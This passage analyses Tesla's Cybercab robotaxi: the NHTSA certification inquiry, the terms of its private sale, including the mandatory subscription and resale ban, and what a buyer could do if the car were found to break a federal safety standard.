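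Tesla is also testing Cybercabs in states where it has not opened a service. Lambert reported that Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis in Philadelphia, and the Cybercabs there have human supervisors. In early November about two dozen Cybercabs were driving around Detroit out of a Tesla repair centre in Southfield, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. Tesla has not said when it might carry passengers there.

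The Detroit cars have human drivers and "temporary steering wheels". If that description is accurate, Tesla can attach driver controls to a Cybercab and remove them later. NHTSA asked about this in request 5 of the Special Order. The cars may instead be the test variants described in Tesla's emergency guide, which have steering wheels that contain an airbag and would be harder to remove. Either way, the tests do not show that Tesla used removable controls to certify its taxis.

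### Whether the inquiry has changed Tesla's plans

No source shows that Tesla changed its plans because of the inquiry. When the company notified NHTSA of the launch, it said it would gradually add vehicles and locations, and it has done both. It announced private sales on October 21, nine days before its sworn answers were due, and opened orders two weeks after the deadline.

Tesla's longer-term plans still depend on cars without driver controls. It intends to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Austin by the end of the summer of 2027 to make room for the Cybercab. It has also announced a €3 billion expansion near Berlin, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, according to IT之家. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has spoken of having two million Cybercabs in the United States, but Kothari is sceptical of that figure because Tesla has often missed such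 targets.

Tesla also plans a Model Y robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. That car would raise many of the same certification questions as the Cybercab, so Tesla does not seem to be trying to avoid the dispute by changing its designs. If regulators ruled against it, Tesla could put the controls back in the Model Y, which it already builds with them, but adding them to the Cybercab would be more expensive.

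Tesla had promised a gradual rollout before NHTSA opened the inquiry, and it has given practical reasons for the slow start to sales. The inquiry might still have influenced the company in ways that are not visible, for instance if Tesla slowed the expansion or limited private sales on legal advice.

Tesla's shares fell nearly 6 percent on September 4, the day NHTSA announced the audit query. It was also the first full day of trading after the launch, and Xinhua noted that Tesla had given no price, delivery date or timetable for expansion there. Some investors may have sold because that disappointed them. The shares fell again on September 15, five days after NHTSA issued the Special Order. The two falls are weak evidence of what investors thought of the certification, particularly without a comparison with the rest of the market.

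### How the sales plan developed

Tesla first looked for business customers, posting a form around the launch for companies interested in buying Cybercabs. Teslarati reported that investors had discussed buying groups of the cars and putting them on Tesla's ride-hailing network, with Tesla taking a fee.

On the October 21 earnings call, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said of sales to individual buyers that "we're trying to get to customers by the end of this year", according to Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Moravy added that every Cybercab built so far was going into Tesla's own fleet. Musk then said that Tesla would own most Cybercabs and that the first private customers would more or less be beta testers.

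Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that Tesla described these first deliveries as a small pilot to learn how ownership, delivery and fleet management work once the cars leave its direct control. Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that a customer could not use such a car.

Tesla opened Cybercab orders to private buyers on November 13. It announced the offer on its Robotaxi account on X, and only invited customers could buy (TechSpot, *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*, 2026). The car costs $29,990 before taxes, just under the $30,000 Musk originally promised, and buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit. The ordering page listed Austin for the first deliveries, according to Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026).

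The car will not operate without an "Autonomy Subscription" at $299 a month. The purchase price includes the first month. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, estimated the cost over ten years at about $65,600, before taxes and insurance:

$29,990 + (119 months × $299) = $65,571

More than half of that is the subscription. Besides software, it covers connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, even tyres and windshield replacements.

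Tesla told invited buyers that the car is only "available in supported service areas". Potter lists eight supported cities, five in Texas and three in Florida. Tesla was offering private owners the use of Cybercabs in all eight, but it was running its own in only one of them when it opened orders, and in two by November 19. The first buyers would be in Austin, where Tesla has run the car longest.

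At the annual shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and many more in 2027. Levin noted that this would be the first sale to the public of a self-driving vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.

Musk also said that Tesla had not finished the software an owner needs to rescue a stuck Cybercab. He expected it in "like a week or two", or between about December 10 and 17. Tesla's staff can already move stuck taxis remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., but private owners could not yet do so. Dow's objection was therefore more accurate in early December than the November order page suggested. If Tesla waits for this software, the first private owners will not get their cars before about December 10.

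### What Tesla controls after the sale

A buyer would own the Cybercab but have much less control over it than over an ordinary car. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, described the first sales agreements, which Axios had obtained:

- An owner may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. An owner who does so faces a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.
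- An owner generally may not lend the car to someone unless the owner rides along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app.
- An owner may not earn money from the car through ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorization.
- The owner must buy insurance, even though Tesla's software does all the driving.

Tesla can also change the areas in which the car operates. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) reports that the agreement requires owners to keep the subscription active, and Potter adds that Tesla may suspend autonomous driving if an owner breaks the terms. An ordinary Cybercab cannot go anywhere without its automated driving system, whereas owners of most cars can still drive them after losing a driver-assistance feature.

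Some of these terms have a plausible safety purpose. Tesla knows the condition of its cars and where its software works, and it may not want a stranger to send an empty Cybercab somewhere it can't drive safely. The ban on resale is harder to explain as a safety measure. It may be meant to deter speculators while the car is scarce, or to keep a small pilot under Tesla's supervision. The $50,000 penalty is two-thirds more than the price of the car.

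### What a private sale changes

Tesla loses some of the arguments it can make about its own taxis, such as the one over when a car enters commerce, if it sells to private buyers. Section 30112 requires a new car to comply when it is sold or offered for sale. Tesla arguably began offering the Cybercab for sale on November 13, when it invited customers to order one. If the Cybercab breaks a standard that applies to it, that offer was unlawful, whether or not Tesla has delivered any cars.

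The argument about temporary controls also becomes harder to make, because a Cybercab certified with a detachable brake pedal would still need it when the car reached its buyer. Potter writes that Tesla describes the car as having no steering wheel or pedals "in its normal setup", which leaves open the possibility of another setup. He also mentions a "hidden joystick control" that has drawn scrutiny. A joystick might help someone move a stuck car, but it would not satisfy FMVSS 135 because it is not a foot control.

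A sale would help Tesla in one respect, because a successful inconsequentiality petition could cover a car that Tesla no longer controls. NHTSA has mainly been concerned with whether the manufacturer still has the car to sell, so a contract term letting Tesla disable the car remotely would probably not count as control, though an objector could argue that it does.

### A buyer's position if the car fails a standard

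Suppose a customer takes delivery of a Cybercab in Austin on December 20, 2026, and on January 20 Tesla concludes that the car does not meet the foot-brake rule. The customer has paid $29,990 plus taxes, and the subscription's free month is ending.

Tesla would have five working days, until January 27, to notify NHTSA. Tesla would then normally have up to 60 days to write to owners, so the customer might not receive a letter until late March. If NHTSA made the finding and Tesla contested it, the customer would wait longer, because she could claim a remedy only after a final decision.

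Federal law would let an owner keep using the car in the meantime, but because the car has no steering wheel, she would depend on Tesla to keep the automated driving system running. Tesla could shrink the area where the car operates, and state officials might object to its use.

Tesla would choose between repair, replacement and a refund. A repair would mean fitting a foot brake. This is technically possible, since Tesla builds test variants with one, but it would add a control to a car whose design depends on passengers not intervening in the driving. If several standards were at issue, Tesla might also have to add mirrors and a turn-signal control. Replacement would be no easier, because another Cybercab would have the same problem. A Model Y might count as reasonably equivalent, though a customer who wanted a two-seat driverless car might disagree.

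For a few cars, a refund would be the simplest remedy. If the allowance for depreciation were spread evenly over ten years, a customer who returned the car after one month would lose about $250 and get back roughly $29,740. Refunding 100 such customers would cost Tesla less than $3 million, probably much less than redesigning and retrofitting the car, which is one reason a small pilot limits Tesla's risk. A refund might not cover subscription payments or insurance, which the customer might have to claim under her contract or state law.

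An owner might also get nothing if Tesla persuaded NHTSA that a missing pedal is inconsequential to safety. She might wait a year for that decision, as Tesla did in the headlight case, but could then keep using the car as before.

Selling the car would be a poor way for the owner to avoid waiting for a recall. The federal ban on selling noncomplying cars ends after the first retail purchase, so the Safety Act would not stop her from selling it to another private buyer, but Tesla's contract would prohibit the sale unless the company gave permission. Owners of ordinary cars can accept a lower price instead of waiting, but her penalty for an unauthorized sale would exceed anything she was likely to get for the car.

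The recall remedies are for owners, so they would not cover a customer who had only placed an order. Tesla describes the $1,000 deposit as non-refundable, but it would struggle to justify keeping the money if it could not lawfully deliver the car.

Muller writes that it is unclear which insurers will cover a privately owned driverless car, or how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash. A finding of noncompliance would not settle either question. Someone injured in the car could cite the missing brake pedal, but would normally still have to show that a pedal would have made a difference, for example because a passenger saw the danger in time to brake. The owner could respond that she had no way to drive the car.
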